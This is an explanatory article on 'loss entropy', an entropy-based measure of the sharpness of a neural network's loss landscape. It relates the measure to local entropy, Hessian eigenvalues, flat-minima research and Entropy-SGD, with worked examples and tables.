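# Loss entropy: measuring the sharpness of a neural network's loss landscape by an entropy over weight perturbations

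## The loss landscape, sharpness and entropy

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A small image classifier has tens of thousands of them, and a large language model has billions. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss L(w), the average error that a network with weights w makes on the training data. The loss landscape is a map in which each point is a possible setting of the weights and the height of the ground is the loss there, so training is a walk downhill. Some networks end training on flat ground, where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss, and others on sharp ground, where the same changes raise it a great deal.

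Loss entropy is one way to measure how sharp the loss landscape is around a trained network. The method makes many copies of the network, changes each copy's weights slightly at random, and gives each copy a share that is larger the lower its loss. The entropy measures how evenly these shares are spread. An even spread means that most of the changes did little harm, so the landscape is flat around the network. Researchers are interested in this measure partly because of an old and much disputed idea that networks in flat regions make fewer mistakes on data outside their training set, and partly for the more practical reason that a network's weights may be disturbed.

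### A landscape with two weights

We can draw the loss landscape of a network with two weights as a surface, with the weights on the horizontal axes and the training loss as height. A minimum is a point from which no small step leads downhill. The loss on unseen data (in practice, test data) forms another surface over the same weights, usually similar in shape but slightly higher and slightly shifted. The generalisation gap is the error on unseen data minus the error on the training data.

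The usual intuition for why flatness should matter relies on that displacement. A network at the bottom of a narrow ravine in the training landscape may sit partway up the ravine's wall in the test landscape. On a broad plain, the same displacement raises the loss only slightly. This is only an intuition, and it assumes that the displacement is equally large in both cases.

Steepness near a minimum has a standard mathematical description. A perturbation, ε, is a small change added to the trained weights, and the loss increase is ΔL(ε) = L(w+ε) − L(w). Expanding the loss around w gives

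ΔL(ε) ≈ gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε

where g is the gradient, the list of slopes along each weight, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Each entry of H records how fast the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves. At a minimum the slopes are all zero, so the first term drops out and ΔL(ε) ≈ ½ εᵀHε.

The loss L = w₁² + w₂² + w₁w₂ has its minimum at the origin. Its Hessian has 2 in both diagonal entries and 1 in both off-diagonal entries. A step of length t from the minimum raises the loss by 1.5t² in the direction (1, 1) but by only 0.5t² in the direction (1, −1). These are the principal directions, and the curvatures along them, 3 and 1, are the eigenvalues λ of the Hessian. With any number of weights, a perturbation from a minimum that moves a distance aᵢ along each principal direction i changes the loss by ΔL ≈ ½ Σ λᵢaᵢ². A displacement of 0.1 therefore raises the loss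 by about 0.5 along a direction with curvature 100 and by about 0.005 along one with curvature 1.

The eigenvalues of a real network's Hessian differ enormously in size. Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, computed all of them for a network of about 47,000 weights that had learned to read handwritten digits. About 94% were smaller than 0.0001 in size, while the largest was almost 40, so a step along the sharpest direction changed the loss at least several hundred thousand times as much as an equal step along most of the others. A few eigenvalues were negative, down to −0.46, which means that training had not reached a true minimum. According to Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, trained networks commonly have a few large eigenvalues and many near zero, and wide connected valleys describe the landscape better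 than separate bowls do.

The quadratic formula is therefore an approximation. It is least accurate for large perturbations, and along nearly flat directions, where the quadratic term almost vanishes and higher-order terms determine how the loss changes. The formula is commonly used for the late phase of training. For example, *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory of that phase on it.

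### Entropy, temperature and the Gibbs distribution

The entropy of a probability distribution measures how spread out it is. For probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the entropy in nats is S(q) = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ. Four equally likely states have an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.386, and a distribution with one certain state has an entropy of 0. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of states, which is 4 and 1 in these examples.

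Relative entropy, KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), measures how far a distribution q departs from a starting distribution p. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. When p is uniform over four states, KL(q‖p) is ln 4 − S(q), the entropy lost in going from p to q.

In statistical physics, the Gibbs distribution gives the probability that a system at temperature T occupies a state of a given energy. Higher-energy states are less likely, by a factor exp(−energy/T). Replacing energy with the loss increase ΔL(ε) gives a distribution over perturbations, q(ε) ∝ p(ε) exp(−ΔL(ε)/T), where p is the distribution that produced the perturbations. Here T has the units of the loss and determines what counts as a large loss increase.

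Suppose there are four perturbed copies of a network, equally likely to begin with, whose losses rise by 0, 1, 2 and 4.

| Temperature T | Share of each copy under q (%) | Entropy of q | Effective number of copies | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98.2, 1.8, 0.03, 0.00 | 0.093 | 1.10 | 1.293 |
| 1 | 65.7, 24.2, 8.9, 1.2 | 0.888 | 2.43 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 29.5, 26.7, 24.1, 19.8 | 1.376 | 3.96 | 0.010 |

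At a low temperature only the undamaged copy counts, while at T = 10 all four count almost equally because even a loss increase of 4 is small relative to the temperature. The formula depends only on the ratio ΔL/T, so a flatter network whose losses rose by a tenth as much (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4) would have an entropy of 1.376 at T = 1, against 0.888 for the sharper one. An entropy value therefore can't be interpreted without its temperature.

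An exponential is used to favour low loss because the resulting Gibbs distribution has the lowest free energy of any distribution q. The free energy is the average loss increase under q plus T·KL(q‖p). In the example at T = 1, leaving the four copies equally likely gives a free energy of 1.75 + 0 = 1.75, and putting all the probability on the undamaged copy gives 0 + 1.386 = 1.386. The Gibbs distribution gives the minimum, 0.468 + 0.499 = 0.967. In general, the minimum equals −T log Z, where Z is the average of exp(−ΔL/T) over the unweighted perturbations.

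The quantity log Z is called local entropy, and Chaudhari and colleagues warn that it differs from the entropy of q. If all four copies had a loss increase of 5, the Gibbs distribution would be uniform and its entropy would be at its maximum, 1.386, as if no perturbation had done any harm, but log Z would fall from 0 to −5. Entropy measures how unequal the damage is, while log Z also reflects how severe it is. Loss entropy measures only the inequality, so it can be misleadingly high when perturbations are large enough to ruin every copy equally.

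Real perturbations are continuous, so the sums become integrals and the entropy depends on the units. For example, expressing the weights in thousandths adds ln 1000 to the entropy for every weight. The entropy of the unweighted perturbations increases by the same amount, so loss entropy compares the entropy of q with theirs.

### Where the idea of flat minima came from

The two works that started this subject used networks that are tiny by present standards, and later work has qualified the conclusions of both.

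Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed searching for flat minima in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) and gave the full argument in *Flat Minima* (1997), which defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They drew a box around a given setting of the weights, as wide along each weight as that weight could move without noticeably changing the network's outputs. The volume of the box determines how many bits are needed to specify the weights. A sender can specify each weight by repeatedly halving its range of allowed values, using one bit each time to indicate the correct half, until the remaining interval fits inside the box. A weight that tolerates an error of ±10 needs about ten fewer bits than one that tolerates ±0.01.

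The link between bits and generalisation relies on the principle of minimum description length, that the models giving the shortest description of the data tend to predict best. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned this principle into a training method that rewards large boxes. On a noisy classification task with 200 training points, where the lowest possible error was 9.27%, ten networks trained in the ordinary way ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, and ten trained for flatness ended 0 to 0.25 points above it. On weekly forecasts of the German stock index, scored so that 100 means predicting every move correctly, the new method averaged 21.3, the best rival 13.0 and ordinary training 8.1. The method also switched off most of the hidden units in the classification networks, so these results don't show how much of the benefit came from flatness and how much from having a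 smaller network.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) points out that the classical bit-counting argument assumes that different weights always give different functions, which is false for neural networks. With two weights and a bowl-shaped loss, the area in which the loss stays within a tolerance τ of the minimum is 2πτ/√(λ₁λ₂), where λ₁ and λ₂ are the curvatures, so specifying the weights takes one more bit each time the tolerance is halved. If one of the weights has no effect, the bowl becomes a valley, and each halving takes only half a bit. Going from a tolerance of 1 to 1/256 therefore takes eight more bits in the bowl and four in the valley, whereas making both of the bowl's curvatures four times larger adds two bits at any tolerance. Redundant directions thus matter more than curvature when the tolerance is small. In Pythia language models with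 up to 6.9 billion parameters, Urdshals and colleagues found that, over much of training, an estimate of this redundancy had a nearly linear relationship (R² of 0.98) with how coarsely they could round the weights. This supports the link between the loss landscape and the number of bits needed, but leaves open how that number relates to performance on unseen data.

The second founding work, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016), made sharpness a mainstream topic. Each training step estimates the downhill direction from a sample of the data, called a batch. Large batches are easy to split across many machines, but practitioners had noticed that they gave worse networks. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set, from five random starts each, until the loss stopped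 improving.

The sharpness score is based on the highest loss found in a small box around the trained weights, where each weight w can move by up to 0.001(|w| + 1). The score is the rise from the trained loss to this highest loss, divided by one plus the trained loss, times 100. A score of 925 therefore means that the loss rose by more than nine somewhere in the box.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch (%) | Test accuracy, large batch (%) | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
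|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.23 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.39 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 images | 80.04 | 77.26 | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 images | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.68 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 images | 49.58 | 46.45 | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 images | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.8 | 422 |

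Training accuracy was above 98% throughout, so the large-batch networks had learned their training data about as well as the small-batch ones. (Keskar and colleagues use "generalization gap" for the drop in test accuracy from small to large batches, which is not the usual meaning.) In every row the large-batch network is sharper and less accurate, but larger increases in sharpness did not always come with larger drops in accuracy. On the digits, sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell 0.2 points, while on the shallow CIFAR-100 network sharpness rose only about ninefold and accuracy fell 3.1 points.

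Keskar and colleagues attributed the pattern to noise. Small batches give rough estimates of the downhill direction, and this noise pushes the weights out of narrow basins. To test this, they saved a small-batch run after each of its 100 passes through the data and continued every saved copy with large batches. Copies saved early in the run ended sharper and less accurate than copies saved late. They also found that the loss around a large-batch solution rose steeply in only about 5% of the space.

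Their appendix reports a result that doesn't fit easily with the simple account that sharper minima generalize worse. When they added shifted, rotated and mirrored copies to the image data, the two deep convolutional networks trained with large batches matched or beat their small-batch counterparts in accuracy, yet their sharpness stayed at 469 and 271. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) examined the accuracy deficit of large-batch training, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that adjusting the number of weight updates can remove it completely.

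### Three meanings of stability

Sharpness also comes up in discussions of stability, a word that covers three separate properties in this literature.

Training stability concerns whether training converges or diverges. Each step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a step size η. In a quadratic bowl, this multiplies the distance from the minimum along each principal direction by |1 − ηλ|, where λ is the Hessian eigenvalue for that direction. The distance shrinks if η is below 2/λ and grows if η is above it. If the largest eigenvalue is 3, the limit is 0.667. A step size of 0.5 then halves the distance along that eigenvalue's direction at every step, while 0.8 makes it 29 times larger after ten steps. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) states that gradient descent converges from every starting point when the step size is below the limit set by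 the largest eigenvalue, and diverges from almost every starting point when it is above.

In real networks, the largest eigenvalue often rises to this limit and stays there, a behaviour called the edge of stability. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small image classifiers with ten optimisers over a wide range of step sizes. At the larger step sizes, the largest eigenvalue settled at a value inversely proportional to the step size. A low largest eigenvalue may therefore reflect the chosen step size as much as the solution. Language models can start training above the limit. Zhou and colleagues found that curvature was very high in the first steps and then fell quickly. When they shortened the usual gradual increase of the step size to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled.

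A finished network's robustness to weight changes is the property closest to what loss entropy measures. Rounding the weights to a few bits to save memory changes each of them slightly. *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026) reports that when Gaussian noise was added to all the weights at once, in proportion to their typical size, the loss of a standard GPT language model rose 3.5 times faster than that of nGPT, a variant with normalised weights. On analogue chips, circuit noise and ageing components also physically alter the weights. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) treats resistance to such errors as a goal in its own right, whether or not flatness improves performance on unseen data.

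Run-to-run stability is whether two nearly identical training runs end in the same basin of the loss landscape. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) introduced the usual test, which trains two copies of a network on the same data in different orders, then measures the error along the straight line between their final weights. If the error rises along that line, a barrier separates the copies and they lie in different basins.

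In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all randomness from training and disturbed one copy of the network once. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies into different basins. Half a percent of the way through, the same disturbances produced much lower barriers between the copies, and after the halfway point only very large ones, around 10% of the initial weight scale, had any effect. Pre-trained networks were far more stable, but more pre-training did not always make them more so. On two language tasks, the most heavily pre-trained version of the language model BERT had the highest barriers. Two runs can end in different basins with equally flat and accurate minima, so we can't tell from a measure computed around one finished network whether a second run would have ended in the same basin.

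## Writing down the definition

"Loss entropy" is a nonstandard name with no fixed formula in the literature. The established term is local entropy, which usually means log Z, although some physicists use it for an entropy in the strict sense. We therefore have to build the definition of loss entropy from the Gibbs distribution, in four steps.

First, draw perturbations ε from the Gaussian p = N(0, σ²I), which adds independent noise of standard deviation σ to each of the network's N weights. Next, multiply the probability of each perturbation by exp(−ΔL(ε)/T). The products no longer add up to one, so divide them by their total,

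Z = ∫ p(ε) exp(−ΔL(ε)/T) dε

which gives the Gibbs distribution q(ε) = p(ε) exp(−ΔL(ε)/T)/Z. Finally, take the entropy of q and subtract the entropy of p:

loss entropy = S(q) − S(p), where S(q) = −∫ q(ε) log q(ε) dε

All logarithms are natural, and S(p) = (N/2) log(2πeσ²). The exponential of loss entropy is the ratio of q's volume to p's, so a value of 0 means the volumes are equal and a value of −1 means q's volume is about 37% of p's.

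There is a trap here for anyone who computes the measure from samples. Suppose we draw K perturbed copies from p and give each a share proportional to exp(−ΔL/T). As K grows, the entropy of these shares minus log K approaches −KL(q‖p), which is not the same as S(q) − S(p). The two agree when p is uniform, as it was for the four equally likely copies in the earlier example. For a Gaussian p the relation is

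S(q) − S(p) = −KL(q‖p) − ½(N − ⟨‖ε‖²⟩/σ²)

where ‖ε‖² is the squared length of a perturbation and angle brackets mean an average under q. The average squared length under p is Nσ², so the last term measures how far the weighting pulls the perturbations in towards the trained weights. The same shares give an estimate of that average, so the correction needs no extra evaluations of the loss.

### How it relates to local entropy

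By the definition of q, log(q(ε)/p(ε)) = −ΔL(ε)/T − log Z for every perturbation. If we average both sides under q, the left side becomes KL(q‖p), and rearranging gives

log Z = −⟨ΔL⟩/T − KL(q‖p)

This is the earlier free-energy formula divided by −T. Its first term accounts for the damage that remains after the weighting, and loss entropy omits that term.

We can also write the gap between the two measures directly. Since q falls to zero far from the trained weights, an integration by parts gives N − ⟨‖ε‖²⟩/σ² = ⟨ε·∇L(w+ε)⟩/T, where ∇L(w+ε) is the gradient at the perturbed weights. Substituting this into the two formulas above gives

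S(q) − S(p) = log Z + (⟨ΔL⟩ − ½⟨ε·∇L(w+ε)⟩)/T

The quantity ε·∇L(w+ε) is the rate at which the loss rises per fractional increase in the length of ε. If scaling any perturbation by a factor c multiplies its loss increase by cᵏ, this rate is k·ΔL, and the gap is (1 − k/2)⟨ΔL⟩/T. The gap is zero when k = 2, as it is for a quadratic loss at its minimum.

### The closed form for a quadratic loss

At a minimum of a quadratic loss, ΔL = ½ Σ λᵢaᵢ², where aᵢ is the distance moved along principal direction i. A Gaussian with equal spread in every direction looks the same along any set of axes, so the problem splits into N separate one-dimensional ones. Along direction i, the exponent of q is −½aᵢ²(1/σ² + λᵢ/T). That is a Gaussian again, with its variance reduced from σ² to

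sᵢ² = σ²/(1 + σ²λᵢ/T)

The integral for Z gives the product of the ratios sᵢ/σ. The entropy of a one-dimensional Gaussian is ½ log(2πe) plus the logarithm of its width, so going from p to q changes the entropy by log(sᵢ/σ) in each direction. Both routes lead to the same sum:

log Z = S(q) − S(p) = −½ Σ log(1 + σ²λᵢ/T)

For the two-weight bowl with curvatures 3 and 1 and σ = T = 1, the widths shrink from 1 to 0.5 and 0.71, and the formula gives −½ log 8, or −1.040. By the identity, this is minus the sum of an average loss increase of 0.625 and a relative entropy of 0.415. If both curvatures are a tenth as large, the formula gives −0.179.

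For the digit classifier whose full Hessian Chaudhari and colleagues computed, the sharpest direction (λ close to 40) contributes about −1.86 when σ²/T = 1. Each of the roughly 44,800 eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude contributes at most 0.00005 in magnitude, but together they could contribute up to 2.2, more than the sharpest direction. Doubling the largest eigenvalue from 40 to 80 lowers the sum by only 0.34, whereas a measure that used the eigenvalue itself would double.

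Negative eigenvalues increase the sum. The most negative one in that network, −0.46, adds 0.31, because q spreads further than p along a direction in which the loss falls. Loss entropy can therefore be positive, which −KL(q‖p) never is. If σ²/T exceeds about 2.2, the term 1 + σ²λ/T for this eigenvalue turns negative and the formula breaks down. Only the quadratic approximation fails here, and the definition still holds, because Z stays finite for a loss that cannot fall below zero.

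The closed form also gives a bound on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. If no eigenvalue is negative, every term in the sum has the same sign, so the largest eigenvalue is at most (T/σ²)(1/Z² − 1). In the two-weight bowl this limit is 7, and the true value is 3. In *Learning to Generalize Provably in Learning to Optimize*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for convex losses that need not be quadratic. Under a further technical assumption, higher local entropy gives a smaller bound on the norm of the Hessian. They present this as the reason training for local entropy finds flat regions. The loss of a trained network is not convex, as the negative eigenvalues show, so the theorem does not strictly apply.

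A network can have a very low log Z without having any sharp direction. For example, if σ²λ/T = 0.01 in each of a million directions, log Z is about −4,975.

### When the two measures disagree

The two quantities differ when the trained weights are not at a minimum or the loss is not quadratic. The table compares them for a single weight with σ = T = 1. It also includes −KL(q‖p), the value we would get from the shares of sampled copies.

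| Loss increase for a perturbation a | Shape of the loss | log Z | Loss entropy | −KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a²/2 | Bowl, with the weight at the bottom | −0.347 | −0.347 | −0.097 |
| a²/2 + a | The same bowl, with the weight partway up its side | −0.097 | −0.347 | −0.222 |
| a | Even slope | 0.500 | 0 | −0.500 |
| a⁴ | Flat floor with steep walls | −0.478 | −0.658 | −0.297 |
| 1, except at a = 0 | Pinhole in a plateau | −1 | 0 | 0 |

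The second row is the case of a non-zero gradient. Moving the weight up the side of the bowl leaves the curvature alone, so q keeps its width and only its centre shifts. Loss entropy doesn't change. Local entropy rises, because some perturbations now lead downhill and lower the loss. With many weights, the excess of log Z over loss entropy is

½ Σ gᵢ²σ²/(T²(1 + σ²λᵢ/T))

where gᵢ is the slope along principal direction i. A network that stopped training too early can therefore have a higher log Z than the same network at the bottom of its basin. On an even slope, log Z is higher than it would be on level ground. Anyone who reads log Z as flatness should first check that the gradient is small.

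In the fourth row the loss rises faster than a quadratic (k = 4), and loss entropy falls below log Z. The steep walls confine q to a narrow region, but the loss there is low, which raises log Z. The last row is the opposite extreme, k = 0. Loss entropy equals its value for a perfectly flat landscape, as it did for the four equally damaged copies in the earlier example.

*Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape* (2023) found that training dynamics at higher temperatures sample regions of higher curvature, even though the fluctuations at any one temperature look like those of a quadratic loss. If this holds generally, the quadratic formula may describe the Gibbs distribution well at each temperature, but only with curvatures fitted at that temperature. The Hessian at the trained weights would understate those curvatures.

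### Why Entropy-SGD uses log Z

Chaudhari and colleagues wanted something to maximise during training, so that the network would end up in a wide valley. Their definition of local entropy is

F(w, γ) = log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖²) dw′

where γ, which they call the scope, controls how far the integral reaches. They fix the temperature at 1, since γ gives them similar control. With σ² = 1/γ, this is the same as

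F(w, γ) = −L(w) + log Z + (N/2) log(2π/γ)

The last term is constant for a given scope, but comparing values across scopes or network sizes requires removing it first.

They argue against using the entropy of the Gibbs distribution by considering a landscape with a deep narrow valley, a slightly shallower wide one, and a broad region of very high loss. The entropy is largest in the broad region because the loss there hardly varies. (The paper has "smallest" here, but its own formula gives the largest value.) A training method that maximised entropy alone would leave the network there, with terrible performance. F avoids this problem because it depends on a region's depth as well as its width.

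The term −L(w) in F distinguishes the high plateau from a flat valley floor. Every loss increase is zero in both regions, so log Z and loss entropy are zero in both as well. They can't distinguish the two because ΔL subtracts the loss of the trained network. Unlike loss entropy, log Z still detects the pinhole in the table. The missing term hardly matters when we compare finished networks with nearly the same training loss. Otherwise, the training loss needs to be reported alongside either measure.

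*BN-invariant sharpness regularizes the training model to better generalization* (2021) also argues that local entropy is a doubtful objective. It splits Z into a part from perturbations shorter than some distance and a part from longer ones, and argues that the longer ones mainly determine the result. The geometry supports this, since in a network with 47,658 weights, nearly every draw from p has a length within 1% of 218σ. This means p puts nearly all its mass on a thin shell and almost none near the trained weights. But σ sets the radius of that shell, which can be made as small as one likes. I think the objection is a warning about how to interpret σ rather than a reason to drop the measure.

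Local entropy is hard to compute, but its gradient is easier to approximate, and the training method, Entropy-SGD, uses that approximation. The gradient of −F is γ(w − ⟨w′⟩), where ⟨w′⟩ is the average position under the Gibbs distribution. Before each update of the weights, an inner loop uses a sampling method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It takes 5 to 20 noisy gradient steps, with a pull back towards w, and keeps a running average of its positions. The outer step then moves w towards that average.

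On an exactly quadratic loss, this reduces to ordinary gradient descent with the step along direction i multiplied by 1/(1 + σ²λᵢ) at T = 1, so steps are smaller along sharper directions. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so there is no flatter region to move toward. Any preference for wide valleys comes from differences in curvature across the landscape.

This also limits a shortcut in *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (2022), which calls local entropy prohibitive to compute and instead measures sharpness by the norm of its gradient. At the exact minimum of a quadratic loss, the Gibbs average equals the trained weights, so the norm is zero whether the minimum is wide or narrow.

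Chaudhari and colleagues compared Entropy-SGD with standard training on two image datasets and two text datasets. The score for images is the percentage of errors, and the score for text is perplexity, roughly the number of options a model is choosing between at each step. Lower is better for both. The number of passes over the data includes those made by the inner loop.

| Network and data | Entropy-SGD | Standard training | Passes, Entropy-SGD | Passes, standard |
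|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 1.37 ± 0.03 | 1.39 ± 0.03 | 120 | 66 |
| Convolutional, MNIST digits | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 80 | 100 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 images | 7.81 ± 0.09 | 7.71 ± 0.19 | 160 | 180 |
| Recurrent, Penn Tree Bank words | 77.66 ± 0.17 | 78.6 ± 0.26 | 25 | 55 |
| Recurrent, *War and Peace* characters | 1.217 ± 0.005 | 1.226 ± 0.01 | 25 | 40 |

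The two methods tied on images, but Entropy-SGD was slightly better on text and needed about half as many passes there. The MNIST comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the method, because the Entropy-SGD runs also used less dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The inner loop's sampling method doesn't explain the results by itself. When Chaudhari and colleagues trained with Langevin dynamics alone, the CIFAR-10 error was 9.89% after 500 passes.

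They also derived a bound suggesting that Entropy-SGD should generalise better. The proof assumes that no eigenvalue of the Hessian lies in an interval around zero, which they call "admittedly unrealistic". Most eigenvalues of their own digit classifier lie very near zero. Wang and Choromanska (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models*, still list a version of the bound, with a condition on the Hessian, and still define local entropy as log Z in its unnormalised form.

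Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2021), in *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima*, reported the first consistent improvement of Entropy-SGD over standard training on image classification with the same amount of computation. They achieved this with a revised training schedule in which γ starts small, so that the search covers a large region, and grows during training.

### The version from statistical physics

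Entropy-SGD took the idea from the physicist Carlo Baldassi and his collaborators, who had been studying shallow networks with discrete weights. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, Baldassi's group found that such networks have exponentially many isolated minima and a few very dense regions where many good minima lie close together. The solutions in the dense regions generalised well on random data. The isolated minima are so numerous that they would dominate an ordinary Gibbs distribution over the weights, so the group introduced a "robust ensemble", a distribution that amplifies the dense regions.

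One practical form of this uses several copies of the network, called replicas. Each replica is trained on the usual loss plus a penalty for its distance from the average of all the replicas, so the group can settle only in a low-loss region wide enough to hold all of them. Pittorino and colleagues trained deep networks this way and found that three replicas were enough for a significant effect.

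The published quantity closest to loss entropy is in Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2020), in *Wide flat minima and optimal generalization in classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures*. They studied a single-unit classifier that separates two overlapping clouds of points, a model simple enough to analyse with pen and paper in the limit of many weights. Around a reference solution, they considered all weight settings of the same norm at a fixed distance d, and weighted them by exp(−β × number of training errors). From the free energy f and the average energy ε of this distribution they computed

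𝒮 = β(ε − f)

This rearranges the earlier identity. −βf is a logarithm of Z, and adding βε cancels the penalty for the remaining damage, which leaves a true entropy. Baldassi and colleagues then subtracted the entropy of the same shell with no training data, so the result is the logarithm of a fraction of the volume and can't exceed zero. Loss entropy is the same construction with a Gaussian in place of the uniform shell and the training loss in place of the error count. Another difference is that Baldassi and colleagues chose β so that the weighted solutions reached a given training error, instead of fixing the temperature in advance.

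In this model, the normalised local entropy drops steeply near d = 0 for a sharp solution and stays close to zero over a range of d for a flat one. When the two clouds were equally common, a stronger penalty on the size of the weights gave solutions that generalised better and had higher local entropy. The best solutions reached the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on that data. However, the training loss in this model is convex, and Baldassi and colleagues advise care in applying the results to networks with non-convex losses.

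Pittorino and colleagues use a simpler normalised form. They take a ball around the trained weights, find the fraction of its volume where the training error is no higher than at the centre, and divide the logarithm of that fraction by the number of weights. A perturbation either passes or fails, so this version has no temperature and the measures agree. If failing perturbations get a weight of zero and the rest count equally, the remaining damage is zero, and log Z, −KL(q‖p) and S(q) − S(p) all equal the logarithm of the fraction that passes. I suspect this is why the name "local entropy" has caused little trouble among physicists, who often count good solutions, and more among people who apply the formula to a smooth loss.

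The distance d matters too. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) measured local entropy at a series of distances on synthetic data and on MNIST digits. As the labels became more locally mixed, the volume of low-loss weights shrank, most strongly over an inner range of distances. A single local number can't show how this change varies with distance, and the same must be true of loss entropy at a single σ.

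*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025) uses the word entropy differently. It treats the weights as the coordinates of atoms and the loss as their potential energy, and its entropy measures how much of the whole weight space has a given training loss and test accuracy. High-entropy states are therefore the common ones, and they generally did better than the networks that ordinary training found. Loss entropy instead describes a single trained network and its surroundings in weight space.

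## Setting the temperature and the size of the perturbations

The quadratic formula for loss entropy, −½ Σ log(1 + σ²λᵢ/T), depends on the temperature T and the perturbation scale σ only through the ratio σ²/T. Doubling σ and quadrupling T, for example, doesn't change the entropy, so for a quadratic loss there is only one setting to choose.

If the loss has terms beyond the quadratic, the result no longer depends only on the ratio σ²/T. Suppose that moving a single weight by a raises the loss by ½a² + a⁴. Before any weighting, the average loss increase over perturbations is ½σ² + 3σ⁴. With σ = 0.1 and T = 0.01, that average is 0.53 times the temperature, and the quartic term contributes 0.03 of this. With σ = 1 and T = 1, the ratio σ²/T is the same, but the average is 3.5 times the temperature, and the quartic term contributes 3. So σ determines how far from the trained weights the measurement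 reaches, and T determines how big a loss increase counts as large within that range.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) derive the same expansion for the parts of a language model. The perturbations ε and −ε are equally likely, so the odd-order terms average out and the first correction to the quadratic is of order σ⁴. Ji, Wang and Sun express σ as a multiple of the typical size of the weights in each weight matrix, which makes it much easier to judge whether a perturbation is small. The usual settings for large language models are large by this measure, moving each weight by several times its own magnitude and changing the model's predictions.

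### High and low temperatures

At high temperature σ²λᵢ/T is small in every direction, and log(1 + x) is close to x when x is small. The quadratic formula becomes

−log Z ≈ σ² tr(H)/(2T)

where the trace, tr(H), is the sum of the eigenvalues. In this regime the measure is simply the total curvature. Relative entropy needs one more order. Writing xᵢ for σ²λᵢ/T, we have

KL(q‖p) = ½ Σ [log(1 + xᵢ) − xᵢ/(1 + xᵢ)]

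The first-order terms cancel, which leaves

KL(q‖p) ≈ σ⁴ tr(H²)/(4T²)

where tr(H²) is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Squaring gives extra weight to the sharpest directions, so the two quantities can disagree about very simple cases. Eigenvalues of (3, 0) have a smaller sum than (2, 2), 3 against 4, but a larger sum of squares, 9 against 8. At high temperature the first network is therefore flatter by log Z, and the second is flatter by −KL(q‖p), which is what the shares of sampled copies estimate.

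At low temperature xᵢ is large in every direction with positive curvature, and the 1 in log(1 + xᵢ) stops mattering. If r directions are curved and the rest are exactly flat, then

−log Z ≈ (r/2) log(σ²/T) + ½ Σ log λᵢ

with the sum running over the curved directions only. That sum is the log-determinant of the Hessian restricted to those directions. It stays fixed as T falls, while the first term grows by 0.347 nats (half a bit) per curved direction each time T halves. At a low enough temperature the number of curved directions decides the ranking, and the log-determinant only separates networks that have the same number.

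Two networks with two weights each show how the ranking changes between these regimes. Network A has eigenvalues (1, 1), so its loss curves gently in both directions. Network B has eigenvalues (3, 0), so its loss curves more steeply in one direction and is flat in the other. With σ = 1, −log Z is log(1 + 1/T) for A and ½ log(1 + 3/T) for B.

| Temperature T | −log Z, A | −log Z, B | KL(q‖p), A | KL(q‖p), B | Flatter by log Z |
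|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.131 | 0.004 | 0.016 | A |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.318 | Tie |
| 0.01 | 4.615 | 2.854 | 3.625 | 2.355 | B |

A is flatter at every temperature above 1, and B is flatter at every temperature below 1. Both rankings are valid. At T = 10 the total curvature matters most, and A has less of it. At T = 0.01 it matters more that B's weights can move freely in one direction. Making B's valley steeper only lowers the temperature at which the ranking switches. If its eigenvalue were 300 instead of 3, the two networks would tie at T ≈ 0.0034, and B would still be flatter below that. The ranking by KL(q‖p) also switches, but at T ≈ 0.24, so between 0.24 and 1 the two versions of the measure rank the networks in opposite orders.

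Real networks rarely get close to the low-temperature limit of this formula. In the digit classifier that Chaudhari and colleagues analysed, most directions would count as curved only if σ²/T exceeded 10,000, and the negative eigenvalues make the quadratic formula break down at much smaller values.

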